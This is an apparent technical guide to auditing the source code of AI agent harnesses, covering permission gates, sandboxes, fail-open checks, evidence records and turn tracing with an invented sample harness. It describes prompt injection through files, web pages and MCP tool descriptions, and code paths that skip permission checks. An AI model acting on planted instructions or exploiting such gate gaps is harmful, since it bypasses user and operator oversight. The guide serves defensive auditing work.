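# How to audit the source code of an AI agent harness

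## What an agent harness does and what reading its code can show

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by using tools. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, looks at the result and chooses the next step. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software, called the agent harness, does the rest. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. OpenAI's Codex CLI is a similar harness.

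The harness is ordinary software, so people can read its code. A source audit is a close reading of that code to establish which actions the agent can take, which checks run before each action, and what happens when a check malfunctions. Nobody can read a model this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters and the same prompt can yield different replies.

### The parts of a harness

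*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. It defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model, and divides it into seven parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Loop | Calls the model, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results to it and stops when the task ends |
| Model interface | Assembles the prompt, sends it to the model's provider and parses the reply |
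| Tools | Define and carry out the available actions, such as editing a file or running a shell command |
| Context | Selects what the model sees on each call, shortens long histories and keeps notes between sessions |
| Permissions | Settle which actions run, which wait for a person and which the harness refuses |
| Sub-agents | Take over parts of a task |
| Extensions | Let users and outside developers add tools, instructions and code |

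A sub-agent is a second agent loop that the main loop launches to do part of its work. In Claude Code, it has its own context and permissions, so an auditor cannot assume that a check on the main loop also covers the sub-agent. Extensions include hooks, which are user-supplied code that the harness runs at set points, such as just before a tool call. Harnesses often connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

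Harnesses vary enormously in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness, is about 100 lines long, with a single tool and, for safety, limits on cost and steps. The systems that Barbaste and colleagues read total roughly four million lines.

A library for building agents, such as LangChain, differs from a harness in that it has no loop to run until a developer imports it and writes an agent with it. An auditor can learn from the library which checks a developer could have used, but only the harness's own code shows whether the harness calls them. The distinction has become less clear in 2026, as vendors have begun to publish harnesses as importable packages. Still, Barbaste and colleagues found no general-purpose agent library in any of the eleven harnesses. The loops are hand-written, so the auditor has to read each one separately.

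The word "harness" also has an older meaning in testing. An evaluation harness runs a finished agent on a set of tasks and scores the results. For the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built one that prepares a virtual machine, gives the agent a task description, lets it work and scores the output between 0 and 1. It wraps the whole agent, including both the model and the agent's own harness. A high score is evidence that the agent does its tasks well, but almost no evidence of which permission checks it passed along the way.

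### Turns, tool calls and the tool boundary

A turn is everything that happens between one user message and the harness's final reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle within a turn. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. If it returns a tool request, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool requests.

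Such a request is a tool call: a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here is one from the sample harness, a short invented program that supplies the worked examples, in the format that Bolin shows for Codex:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "read_file",
  "arguments": "{\"path\": \"notes/todo.md\"}",
  "call_id": "call_17"
}
```

The `name` field selects the tool. The `arguments` field is a string containing more JSON, which the harness must parse separately, and `call_id` lets the harness match the result to the request. When this message arrives, the model has only produced text and the file is still unopened. The harness's code determines whether any action follows.

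The tool boundary is the code that runs between the arrival of a tool call and the return of its result to the model, and most of an audit takes place there. It should contain both schema validation and a gate. Schema validation compares the call's arguments with the declared names, types and ranges. A gate is any check that can allow, refuse or hold the call. It can be a written rule, a classifier (a second model that judges the action) or a person who clicks "approve". A path to the user's private keys is a valid string, so it passes schema validation, and only a gate can stop it.

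A sandbox is isolation that the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces regardless of what the harness's own code decides. The University of Vermont explains that in Claude Code, permission rules act inside the harness process before a tool runs, while the kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start. That sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files. Codex's sandbox similarly applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin states that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. A claim that an agent runs in a sandbox is therefore incomplete without a list of the tools that run outside it.

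### Why the harness must distrust the model

Much of the text in a model's prompt was written by strangers, because the agent reads web pages, emails, source files and the output of other programs. Any of these can contain instructions planted to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The model can also make a mistake. In both cases the harness receives the same thing, a well-formed tool call that the user did not want.

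*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model as a completely untrusted component. It compares the model to an operating system user whom an attacker may have deceived. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to ask the kernel to act for them. The harness corresponds to the kernel, which must maintain its protections whatever the user does. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, likewise recommends in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* treating the model as any other user and validating its output before passing it to backend functions.

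Bolin's definition of the Codex shell tool declares `command` as an array, but the sample call further down the page passes it as a plain string. Perhaps the author shortened the example for print. A harness must still handle the same mismatch if it occurs at run time, which is a reason to check its code.

A rule written only in the prompt is therefore not enforced. Suppose the sample harness's system prompt contains the sentence "Never delete files outside the project folder", but the code for the `delete_file` tool removes whatever path it receives. The sentence may well make unwanted deletions rarer, but if the model requests the deletion of a file outside the folder, the tool will still delete it. The fix is to have the code resolve the path and check that it is inside the project folder before deleting anything. Anthropic likewise explains in its permissions documentation that instructions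 in a prompt or project file shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Pirch and colleagues found security guidance of this sort in the Markdown files of the agents they studied, and note that later text in the context can override it.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a usable test for what counts as a control: it must work whether or not the model complies. A cap on the number of tool calls passes this test, but a log line fails because it does not change execution. De Macedo ranks prompt instructions as the weakest controls, which seems right, but for an audit it is safer not to count them as controls at all.

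### Three older principles

These ideas are old in computer security. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that someone can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete.

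Anderson then applied the requirements to a working system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system was acting for the program, so the monitor was not always invoked. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

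An auditor can ask the same questions about a harness. Can the agent edit the settings file that holds its own permission rules? Does every code path that runs a tool go through the permission check? Is the code for that check short enough to read in full? Anderson adds that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. A plugin that runs inside the harness process and acts without going through the check therefore belongs in the audit, even if its feature is small.

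*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which matter most in a harness audit. One of these, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they ask designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier decision. Harnesses routinely remember decisions. When a user clicks "always allow", the code must correctly determine what that permission covers and when it lapses.

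Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that its rules don't list as permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this design because a mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. They also argue that line-by-line inspection of code is necessary because normal users don't try unwanted access paths, so those paths don't show up in normal use. They caution that their principles are warnings rather than absolute rules. If a harness breaks one, the auditor has a reason to look more closely but still has to show that there is a defect.

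### When the check itself breaks

When a check errors, times out or is missing, a harness can either let the action proceed, which is called failing open, or refuse it, which is called failing closed. For example, if the classifier that reviews shell commands does not answer within ten seconds, a fail-open harness runs the command unreviewed, while a fail-closed harness does not run it.

*CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", covers failing open. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, and it describes products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which means keeping the product working and the support costs low. The wish is reasonable, because a harness that fails closed stops work whenever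 its classifier is down, and users dislike that. But if the harness fails open, commands run unreviewed during an outage while the administrator may still believe that the classifier reviews every one. MITRE counts this false sense of security as the least of the consequences.

Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes this weakness in a widely used open-source agent. A user could install an untrusted plugin even though the security scan had failed. The entry rates the risk as low. CWE-636 is a useful label in an audit report, but it is broad, and MITRE advises looking first for a more specific CWE entry beneath it.

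### Code, runs and documentation as evidence

An auditor can read the code, run the agent, or read what its developers have written about it. Each method supports a different kind of conclusion.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Which paths lead to an action, and which checks lie on each path | How often the model takes a path; which settings and outside services a given user has |
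| Running the agent | Which paths the agent took in those runs, and with what effect | Every path that no run reached |
| Reading the documentation | What the developers promised | Whether the code matches the promise |

Suppose that, according to the sample harness's documentation, the agent asks before deleting a file. A tester runs 200 tasks, and every deletion triggers a request for approval. However, the code calls the deletion function from two places. One is the tool handler, which checks for approval first. The other is a clean-up routine that runs after a user cancels a task and, without asking, deletes any files the model had marked as temporary. The tests missed this because none of them cancelled a task. Moving the approval check from the tool handler into the deletion function would make it apply to both calls.

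The Air Force's "tiger teams" attacked computers to find their flaws, and Anderson held that when such a team finds none, the system's security is still unknown. Tests on whole agent runs have the same limit, though they remain the best way to confirm a suspected defect. Reading code also can't show everything an auditor needs to know. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on native Windows, for instance, so an auditor who has found the sandbox module sound still does not know whether it protects a particular user. Documentation does not prove how the code behaves, but without it auditors often have no standard to judge the code by, since a deletion without approval is a defect mainly where someone has promised or required approval.

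### The order of work

The auditor first specifies the exact version of the code, the configuration, and the attackers and mistakes that the harness should withstand. The auditor then follows one complete turn through the source, from the user's message to the final reply, to map the tool boundary and everything that feeds it. The next step is to check how the harness validates arguments, whether every route to an action passes its gate, and whether cancellation, time limits and output limits take effect on running tools. The auditor then searches for fail-open paths, which is faster once the gates are known. The auditor turns to the security documentation only after these checks, rewrites each promise as a claim that code or a test can show true or false, and compares it with the implementation. Finally, the auditor confirms suspected defects with tests, reports the root cause and repair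 for each, and repeats the affected checks when the code changes.

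## Preparing the audit: version, configuration, threat model and evidence record

A finding from a source audit holds for one version of the code, in one configuration, against one kind of attacker. If the report leaves any of these out, readers can't check the finding or tell whether it applies to them. The auditor should record all three before reading the code, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the configuration that makes a finding look most serious. For the sample harness, the page might read as follows.

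| Decision | Entry for the sample harness |
|---|---|
| Source | Main repository, at one commit, with its full hash |
| Shipped build | Version 1.4.2 from the package registry; its permission code matches the commit |
| Configuration | Defaults first, then the strict profile from the security guide |
| Operating system | Linux; macOS in a separate pass |
| Extensions | One MCP server, for the issue tracker; no hooks or plugins |
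| Attacker | Anyone who can write a web page or file that the agent reads |
| Must not happen | A write outside the project folder without the user's approval |

### The pinned commit and the shipped build

A commit is a saved state of a repository. Its hash, a long string that the version-control program Git computes from the contents, identifies it exactly. Version names are less reliable. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI projects that publish development snapshots under names like "2.3.dev" or keep moving a "latest" tag to the newest release. A week after an audit, "latest" may refer to a different program.

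*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of thirteen open-source coding agents. It pins each agent to a commit because several were changing during the study, and it lists the hashes, so anyone can open the same lines.

The auditor also has to pin the right repository. In mid-2026 the developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, restructured it, and its loop is now in a separate repository from the application. An auditor who pinned only the application would have an exact hash for code that doesn't contain the loop.

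Users run a packaged build, which may differ from the code in the repository. The best check is to build the pinned commit and compare the result with the file the vendor ships. The two often differ in harmless ways, such as timestamps, so the auditor may have to unpack the shipped file and compare only the code that matters for security.

With a closed program even that may be impossible. Rombaut left Claude Code out because Anthropic publishes no source repository for its core. Barbaste and colleagues included it, using a source snapshot that had been circulating since March 2026. Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206 by July, and Barbaste and colleagues call this analysis the least reproducible part of their study. They followed the changelog but did not count its entries as evidence about the source. They also found that some of the prompt text in the snapshot, including numerical limits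 on the length of replies, goes only into Anthropic's internal builds, so even a snapshot of the right date can mislead a reader about what customers run. A snapshot is useful for deciding what to test, but any finding from it remains a hypothesis about the shipped program until a test on that program confirms it.

Some behaviour depends on data the program fetches while it runs. Codex downloads its prompts for each model from a catalogue on OpenAI's servers, and the catalogue also controls some tool settings. Older prompt files are still in the repository, but Barbaste and colleagues found that no code refers to them any more, so an auditor who read them would be studying prompts Codex no longer uses. The auditor should save a dated copy of what the server sends, or state that this data is outside the audit.

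### Configuration, operating system and extensions

The auditor checks the default configuration first because users get it when they install the program and change nothing. The auditor then repeats the relevant checks with the developers' recommended hardened configuration. If a problem appears only under the defaults, a safer default may be enough to fix it, but a problem that appears under both configurations requires a change to the code.

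A hardened configuration can also remove checks. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, compares shell commands with a list of dangerous patterns when it runs them directly on the user's machine. It skips that comparison when it runs them in a container, unless the user has given the container access to a folder on the host. This is presumably because the container limits the damage. An auditor who has approved the pattern check under the default settings can't assume that it still runs after the user switches to a container.

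The two source-code studies disagree about isolation in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which shows why the configuration belongs in the record. Rombaut lists its isolation as "None (local shell)", while Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. Their April snapshot already included sandboxing, so it probably wasn't a late addition. Perhaps Rombaut recorded what happens when the user doesn't turn a sandbox on, and Barbaste and colleagues recorded what the code can do. Both entries could then be correct, but a reader can't use either to determine whether a particular installation has a sandbox.

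The operating system determines which code the auditor has to read. Codex isolates commands with Bubblewrap on Linux, Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and restricted process permissions on Windows. These are separate implementations, so the auditor can infer little about one from the result for another.

Settings can also come from several places. Codex accepts centrally managed company settings, which can restrict what the user and the project may choose. The auditor should list every source of settings and establish which takes precedence when they conflict.

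Extensions need their own list, with the version and origin of each, because they can add gates as well as tools. Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, by default runs its built-in tools without asking the user. Its developers provide an example extension of about 80 lines that adds a gate by asking for confirmation before dangerous commands.

### The assumed attacker

It helps to define an attacker by what they can write. Whoever writes a web page controls text that reaches the model as a tool result. The owner of a repository may also control settings, instruction files and extensions that the harness loads when the user opens the folder. The publisher of an MCP server controls its tool descriptions, which the model reads as trusted context, as Yang and colleagues point out. So a malicious description can influence the model before it has called any tool on that server.

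The list differs between harnesses. OpenClaw connects an agent to more than twenty messaging platforms, so its auditor must consider strangers who send it messages, and must also read the code that decides whose messages it accepts. A harness that takes instructions only from its user's terminal has no such code.

The auditor should also say who is not an attacker, because whether a missing safety control is a defect or a design choice depends on the assumed attacker. Barbaste and colleagues found few safety controls in Aider, a terminal coding agent. They consider this defensible for developers who trust their own users, but a limitation for companies and automated use.

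Pi's developers have made part of this decision. Pi loads a project's extensions only if the user trusts the folder, but it loads instruction files either way, and according to its security documentation, it cannot prevent prompt injection through those files. An auditor would test the trust check on extensions and report the exposure through instruction files as a risk the developers have accepted, since they have already disclosed it.

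The auditor should also plan for the model's own mistakes, which can happen even when every user and file is trustworthy. A check that stops only text resembling an attack will not stop them.

### The evidence record

Rombaut recorded each finding in three parts: an observation of what the code does, a classification that assigns the behaviour to a category and justifies the choice, and evidence in the form of a file path and line number at the pinned commit. For each agent, Rombaut traced the chain of calls in the main loop and filled in this template for nine topics, such as tools, stored state and isolation. A tenth section, for anything that did not fit, collected 47 findings across the thirteen agents. An auditor who works only from a fixed checklist would probably miss such findings.

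Here is one of Rombaut's findings in this form, with an extra row for what remains uncertain. It is about Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and commit | Cline, `71e312e92a` |
| Observation | Each round of tool use leads to another call of `recursivelyMakeClineRequests` from within itself, so the stack of unfinished calls grows with the conversation |
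| Classification | Recursion, because a new call to the function starts each round, where most agents use a loop |
| Evidence | `task/index.ts`, line 2268 |
| Uncertainty | Whether a very long session could exhaust the stack; Rombaut considers this unlikely in normal use |

Recording an observation separately from its classification lets a reader accept the first and dispute the second. For example, if an auditor writes that the sample harness's clean-up routine deletes files without asking for approval, anyone can check this in the source code, even a developer who disputes that it is a defect. In a security audit, each entry should also record the configuration and operating system, since a line of code may run only under some settings.

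Where the code was ambiguous, Rombaut recorded the uncertainty instead of choosing a confident label. Rombaut also recorded missing features explicitly, because a blank entry could mean either that the feature doesn't exist or that nobody looked for it.

When an auditor reports that something is missing from the code, there is no line to cite, so the evidence is the search itself. For example, Barbaste and colleagues found that no harness runs on a general-purpose agent library. They checked each project's declared dependencies, searched for import statements in three programming languages, and repeated the work three months later. They also listed what this method would miss, including internal copies of a library and plugins that load code dynamically. Similarly, an auditor who reports "no permission check in the clean-up routine" needs to record which function names they searched for,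 in which folders, and what kinds of call the search could not find.

Rombaut's practice of citing line numbers at a pinned commit suits an audit better than leaving them out. Those numbers never go out of date, and the developer who has to repair the defect will want them. Barbaste and colleagues omit line numbers because the harnesses change so quickly, which is reasonable in a survey of a whole field.

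### Errors that a second reading exposed

Barbaste and colleagues chose eleven harnesses that differed in design, maturity and market position, and used the newest versions available to them in July 2026. They did not measure how the harnesses ran. Eight of the eleven had already appeared in an April edition of the study, and they kept the old source code to compare with the new. The second reading showed how the harnesses had changed and revealed mistakes in the first.

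The rules that decide which shell commands Codex may run have always been written in Starlark, a small programming language resembling Python. The April edition wrongly presented them as TOML, a format for settings files. Codex keeps other settings in TOML, which may explain the mistake. The difference matters because a TOML file only stores values, whereas a Starlark file is a program that Codex evaluates. Rules can also include examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex tests when it reads the file. An auditor can avoid this mistake by checking which parser the code uses to load the file.

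The authors had also wrongly believed that Mistral Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, could apply an edit when the text to be replaced matched the file only approximately. The code did contain an approximate matcher, but the program used its result only to suggest the closest match in an error message. It is easy to misjudge a function's effect this way when reading one function at a time, and the same mistake about a permission check could hide a serious defect. For example, a function called `is_dangerous` may give the right answer every time while the code that calls it logs the answer and runs the command anyway. An auditor therefore has to follow the result through the calling code to see whether it changes what the program does.

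The April reading of OpenClaw missed a whole plugin, Active Memory, which was already in the release. The plugin runs a separate sub-agent just before the main reply. In a security audit this would be a significant omission, because a sub-agent's tool calls may need their own gate. Checking existing notes doesn't reveal a missing entry, so the auditor should list every plugin in the repository before starting to read, then mark each one as read, skipped or out of scope.

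Aider has thirteen formats for editing files, not fourteen as the April edition sometimes stated. Three other classes remain in its source, but one is commented out of the list of formats and nothing imports the other two. Counting files or classes therefore gives the wrong total, so the auditor should count the formats that the program registers. The same applies to gates, because a permission check has no effect if its code never runs.

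### Reading code with a language model

Both studies used language models to read the code. Rombaut used coding assistants to navigate repositories, trace call chains and write first summaries of unfamiliar code. Barbaste and colleagues used Claude, through Claude Code, to analyse the source and draft the paper. Both papers report verifying the results against the code before keeping them.

A model helps considerably because the larger harnesses are too big to read in full. Codex alone has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Searching for a function's name finds the places that call it directly, but this misses connections in OpenCode, another open-source coding agent. Its components communicate by publishing events that other components receive, and the sender never names the function that will respond. A model can propose the whole sequence of steps from the user's message to the shell command,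 and the auditor can then read the code at each step.

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source automated audit tool built by Yang and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, divides the work by the kind of evidence each question needs. It uses fixed rules to recognise known components with known vulnerabilities, since this is fast and gives the same answer every time. It uses a language model to read the source code of MCP servers and packaged agent skills for flaws that no fixed pattern describes. It also holds conversations with a running agent to find weaknesses that appear only at run time. Each part gathers information about its target, then looks for problems and returns findings with a type, a severity, evidence and a suggested repair. This format also suits a human audit, but generated findings still need the same checks as any others.

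AI-Infra-Guard also treats the files it examines as untrusted, because they may contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. Anyone who opens a repository in a coding assistant faces the same risk, since many harnesses automatically load files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` from the project folder into the prompt. The auditor should turn this loading off and give the assistant a read-only copy of the repository, with no access to passwords or keys.

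Suppose an assistant reports that the sample harness checks permission before running any tool, and cites this function:

```python
def run_tool(call, session):
    if not session.resumed:
        check_permission(call)
    return TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)
```

The function exists and calls the permission check, but only in new sessions. When a user reopens an earlier session, the tool runs without the check. Removing the condition fixes this by making the check run on every call. The assistant's summary would look convincing in a report, and readers would notice the problem only if they opened the cited lines. For each generated observation, the auditor should open the file at the pinned commit, read the conditions around the cited line, and confirm what the program does with the result.

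Rombaut reports that a later check of 296 such claims against the repositories confirmed 267, or 90 per cent. Rombaut corrected 19 and accepted the other 10 as minor simplifications. Most of the corrections were to line numbers that had shifted as the code changed. Line numbers should not shift if both readings use the same commit, so the second may have used newer copies of some repositories.

The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often a model makes errors when it writes an audit on its own, because Rombaut verified the model's observations before including them and also carried out the later check. Checking each claim against the code also doesn't show whether the claims agree with each other. For example, the paper gives the number of agents with an ordinary `while` loop as eight in one place and seven in another. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a developer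 who receives a finding still needs evidence in the code that anyone can inspect.

This kind of check also covers only the claims that someone has made, so it would not have found OpenClaw's missing plugin. To catch omissions, the auditor can run an ordinary text search for places in the repository that start a process, write a file or open a network connection, and then account for every result, including those missing from the model's output.

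## Tracing one complete turn from user message to final reply

After pinning the version and configuration, the auditor follows one ordinary request through the code, from the function that receives it to the function that displays the answer. This produces an ordered list of the functions that run during a turn. Later checks depend on this list because the auditor needs to know every path that leads to an action to tell whether a gate covers them all.

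At each step, the auditor records the function and its line, the data that goes in and comes out, who controls that data, and what the code does if the step fails.

Who controls the data is usually the hardest of these to settle. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness that resists prompt injection, divides the model's input into trusted and untrusted. When a developer starts the session, the user's request, the configured system prompt and the user's private settings are trusted. File contents, command output and any settings file that contributors to the repository can change are untrusted. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) gives a more detailed list of what an attacker might control, which an auditor can use as a checklist: repository files and workflows, instructions and skills, tool interfaces, stored knowledge and memory, outside services and dependencies, and direct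 user input.

The auditor should also check what the code means by "turn", since the word can refer to a single model call or a series of them. In Codex, the function `run_turn` can make many model calls. The function that handles each call was named `run_model_turn` until the commit *rename model turn to sampling request* changed it to `run_sampling_request`. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses "turn" for a single model call in the SuperCoder harness. Under that definition, a limit of 50 turns allows 50 model calls, and one user request could use them all.

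### A worked trace

Here is the core of the invented sample harness, without imports or helper functions. Each append to `session.history` also saves the new item to disk.

```python
# Sample harness: invented for this reference, not a real product

def main():                             # entry point: terminal
    session = load_session() or new_session()
    while True:
        print(run_turn(input("> "), session))

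def on_schedule(job):                   # entry point: timer
    send_email(job.owner, run_turn(job.text, new_session()))

def run_turn(text, session):
    session.history.append(user_message(text))
    for _ in range(MAX_MODEL_CALLS):
        response = query_model(build_prompt(session))
        session.history.append(response)
        calls = parse_calls(response)
        if not calls:
            return response.text
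        for call in calls:
            result = run_tool(call)
            session.history.append(tool_result(call.call_id, result))
    return "Stopped: too many model calls"

def build_prompt(session):
    return [SYSTEM_PROMPT, SCHEMAS, read_if_present("AGENTS.md"),
            *session.history]

def parse_calls(response):
    return [Call(item.name, json.loads(item.arguments), item.call_id)
            for item in response.items if item.type == "function_call"]

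def run_tool(call):
    if call.name not in TOOLS:
        return "Error: unknown tool"
    try:
        validate(call.args, SCHEMAS[call.name])
        check_permission(call)          # raises an error unless it allows the call
        output = TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)
        return output[:MAX_OUTPUT]
    except Exception as error:
        return f"Error: {error}"
```

This `run_tool` already includes the repair from the earlier example, so it checks permission in new and resumed sessions alike.

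Suppose the user types "Read notes/todo.md and summarise it". The harness calls the model twice. The first response requests the file and the second contains the summary, so steps 2 to 4 run again between steps 10 and 11.

| Step | Function | Data in and out | Who controls the data | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry point | `main` | The typed line becomes `text` | User | Program ends |
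| 2. Prompt assembly | `build_prompt` | System prompt, tool schemas, `AGENTS.md` and history become the prompt | Developers, contributors to the repository, user | Program ends |
| 3. Model call | `query_model` | The prompt goes out and a response comes back | Model and its provider | Program ends |
| 4. Parsing | `parse_calls` | The response becomes a call to `read_file` with the path `notes/todo.md` | Model | Program ends, with a call but no result in the history |
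| 5. Tool lookup | `run_tool` | The name selects an entry in `TOOLS` | Model chooses the name, developers write the entries | Model receives an error message |
| 6. Argument validation | `validate` | Arguments and schema go in; nothing comes out | Model | Model receives an error message |
| 7. Gate | `check_permission` | The call goes in; nothing comes out | Model controls the call, user controls the rules | Tool does not run; model receives an error message |
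| 8. Execution | `TOOLS["read_file"]` | The path becomes the file's contents | Whoever wrote the file | Model receives an error message |
| 9. Result handling | `run_tool` | The contents become their first `MAX_OUTPUT` characters | Whoever wrote the file | Model receives an error message, although the tool has run |
| 10. Append to history | `run_turn` | The result and its `call_id` become a history item | Whoever wrote the file | Program ends |
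| 11. Stop condition | `run_turn` | The second response contains no calls, so the loop ends | Model | After `MAX_MODEL_CALLS`, a fixed message replaces the reply |
| 12. Reply | `main` | The summary goes to the terminal | Model, which has read the file | Program ends |

The request succeeds, but the last column shows a defect in step 4. `json.loads` runs outside the `try` block, so if the model writes malformed JSON arguments, the program stops after saving the response. When the user restarts it, `load_session` restores a history that contains a tool call without a result. Parsing the arguments inside the `try` block in `run_tool` would fix this, since the model would get an error message and could correct the call. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that handles all tool errors this way, so a failed action never ends the loop.

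The fourth column shows where control shifts. Up to step 7, an attacker could influence this turn only through `AGENTS.md` or earlier history. Step 8 reads the file's text, step 10 adds it to the history, and the second model call then includes it in the prompt. If the second response had contained another tool call, the file's author might have caused it.

### Finding the steps in a larger codebase

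The easiest way to find the entry point is to look up the command, button or network request that starts a turn and follow it into the code. The input that starts the turn may include settings as well as text. According to *Codex source dive agentic loop*, a program that starts a Codex turn can also set the model, working directory, sandbox and approval behaviour for that turn. An auditor who records only the user's message would miss that the calling program can change the protections.

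The auditor lists every source of text in the prompt, in the order the code adds it. Codex starts with a description of the sandbox and permissions. It then adds any developer instructions from the user's settings file, instructions collected from several other places, a description of the current folder and shell, and finally the user's message. In Bolin's account, the collected instructions and the user's message both have the role `user`. The role therefore doesn't show who wrote a piece of text, so the auditor has to trace each piece back to a file or a person.

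Parsing can also take more than one function. SWE-agent, a research agent, has ten parsers for different output formats, so the auditor has to find the one the chosen configuration uses. AutoCodeRover, an agent for repairing bugs, has a search model that names its tools in ordinary prose and a second model that converts the prose to JSON, with up to five retries. Rombaut found no other agent with this arrangement. The trace needs a separate row for each model, because the second can alter what the first requested.

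Tool lookup depends on when the harness builds its tool list. Codex rebuilds the list before every model request, so a tool that an MCP server adds mid-turn can become available in that same turn.

At this stage, the auditor only needs to note which argument validation and gate functions run, in what order, and whether the tool can still run if one of them refuses. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* has three gates. One rejects paths that lead outside the project, another refuses to overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session, and the last allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.

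Auditors usually pay too little attention to how a harness handles tool results. After the agent edits a Python file, that same harness runs a code checker and adds the findings to the tool's result. The trace should include the checker, even though the model didn't call it. One version of Agentless, a bug-repair program, returns "File is successfully edited" for every edit request and applies the edits later. A success message in the history therefore isn't evidence that the file was written at that point, and the auditor has to find the code that writes it.

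The saved transcript may differ from the tool's output. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a hook that lets a plugin change a tool result before the harness writes it to the transcript. An auditor who uses transcripts as evidence needs to know which plugins do this.

A turn usually ends when the model responds without calling a tool, as in the algorithm that *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives for coding agents. Harnesses often have other stop conditions. SuperCoder also stops when it has used up its allowance of model calls and, in Bhola and colleagues' experiments, after 30 minutes. Hermes has eleven reasons for ending a turn, and a check that makes the model continue if it has changed code without fresh evidence that the code works. The auditor should list every way a turn can end and note which ones produce a reply.

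The final reply may differ from the model's last message. OpenClaw removes a special marker that means "no reply", and it drops text that duplicates what a messaging tool has already sent. Because a messaging tool can send text to people before the turn ends, the auditor should record that route separately from the final reply. OpenClaw's `agent` request returns an identifier immediately while the run continues in the background, so the auditor has to follow the stream of events instead of the function's return value.

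### How the form of the loop changes the trace

The sample harness has a simple loop, and so do most real ones. Rombaut counts seven or eight agents with an ordinary `while` loop, including Codex and Gemini CLI. The auditor can read the steps of such a loop more or less in the order they run, and the exits are mostly `return` and `break` statements in one function. Codex is harder to follow because its loop has two levels that communicate through message channels, so one function submits a request and separate code carries it out.

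Only Cline uses recursion, as its entry in the evidence record showed. Its turn ends when the function returns without calling itself again. The auditor should closely check any code after the recursive call, because it doesn't run until the inner call has returned. Anything that code saves, deletes or sends happens after all the later tool calls, even though it belongs to an earlier one.

Prometheus, another bug-repair agent, is the only one that Rombaut lists with a compiled graph. Its developers define the steps as nodes and the permitted transitions as edges, and a library called LangGraph moves from node to node. The node functions alone don't show their order, so the auditor has to start from the graph's definition in `issue_graph.py` and list the edges with their conditions, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug. Graphs are nested at least four levels deep, and wrapper code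 copies selected data from each level to the next, so the trace should show which fields cross each boundary. Tools also differ between nodes. The editing node has five, while the node that verifies a repair can only run commands, so a single list of available tools would be wrong for most nodes. Cycles end when a condition changes or when LangGraph reaches its step limit, which is 30 for one subgraph and 150 for another.

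Rombaut treats an event log as a way of storing state, not as a form of control flow, but it can change the trace considerably. OpenHands records messages, tool calls and results as events, and its `step()` function reads the log to determine what to do next. According to OpenHands' *Agent*, if the log contains actions waiting for confirmation, `step()` executes them and returns without calling the model. Otherwise, it shortens the history if necessary, queries the model, and turns the response into new events. If an action needs approval, `step()` sets the conversation's status to waiting and returns.

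One approved tool call therefore takes two calls to `step()`, with a person's decision between them. An auditor who reads down from the model call will reach the approval request but not the execution. The documented flow doesn't check the person's answer at the start of the second call, so other code must remove a refused action. The auditor should find that code and add it to the trace.

Mini-SWE-Agent also has a `while` loop, but it uses exceptions to carry control messages. When the agent submits its work, reaches a limit or produces a reply in the wrong format, the code raises an exception (`Submitted`, `LimitsExceeded` or `FormatError`) that contains a message. The `run` function catches the exception, adds the message to the history, and either continues or stops. The code that ends the turn is therefore far from the code that caused it to end. To find the stop conditions, the auditor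 searches for every line that raises one of these exceptions and then reads the code that catches it.

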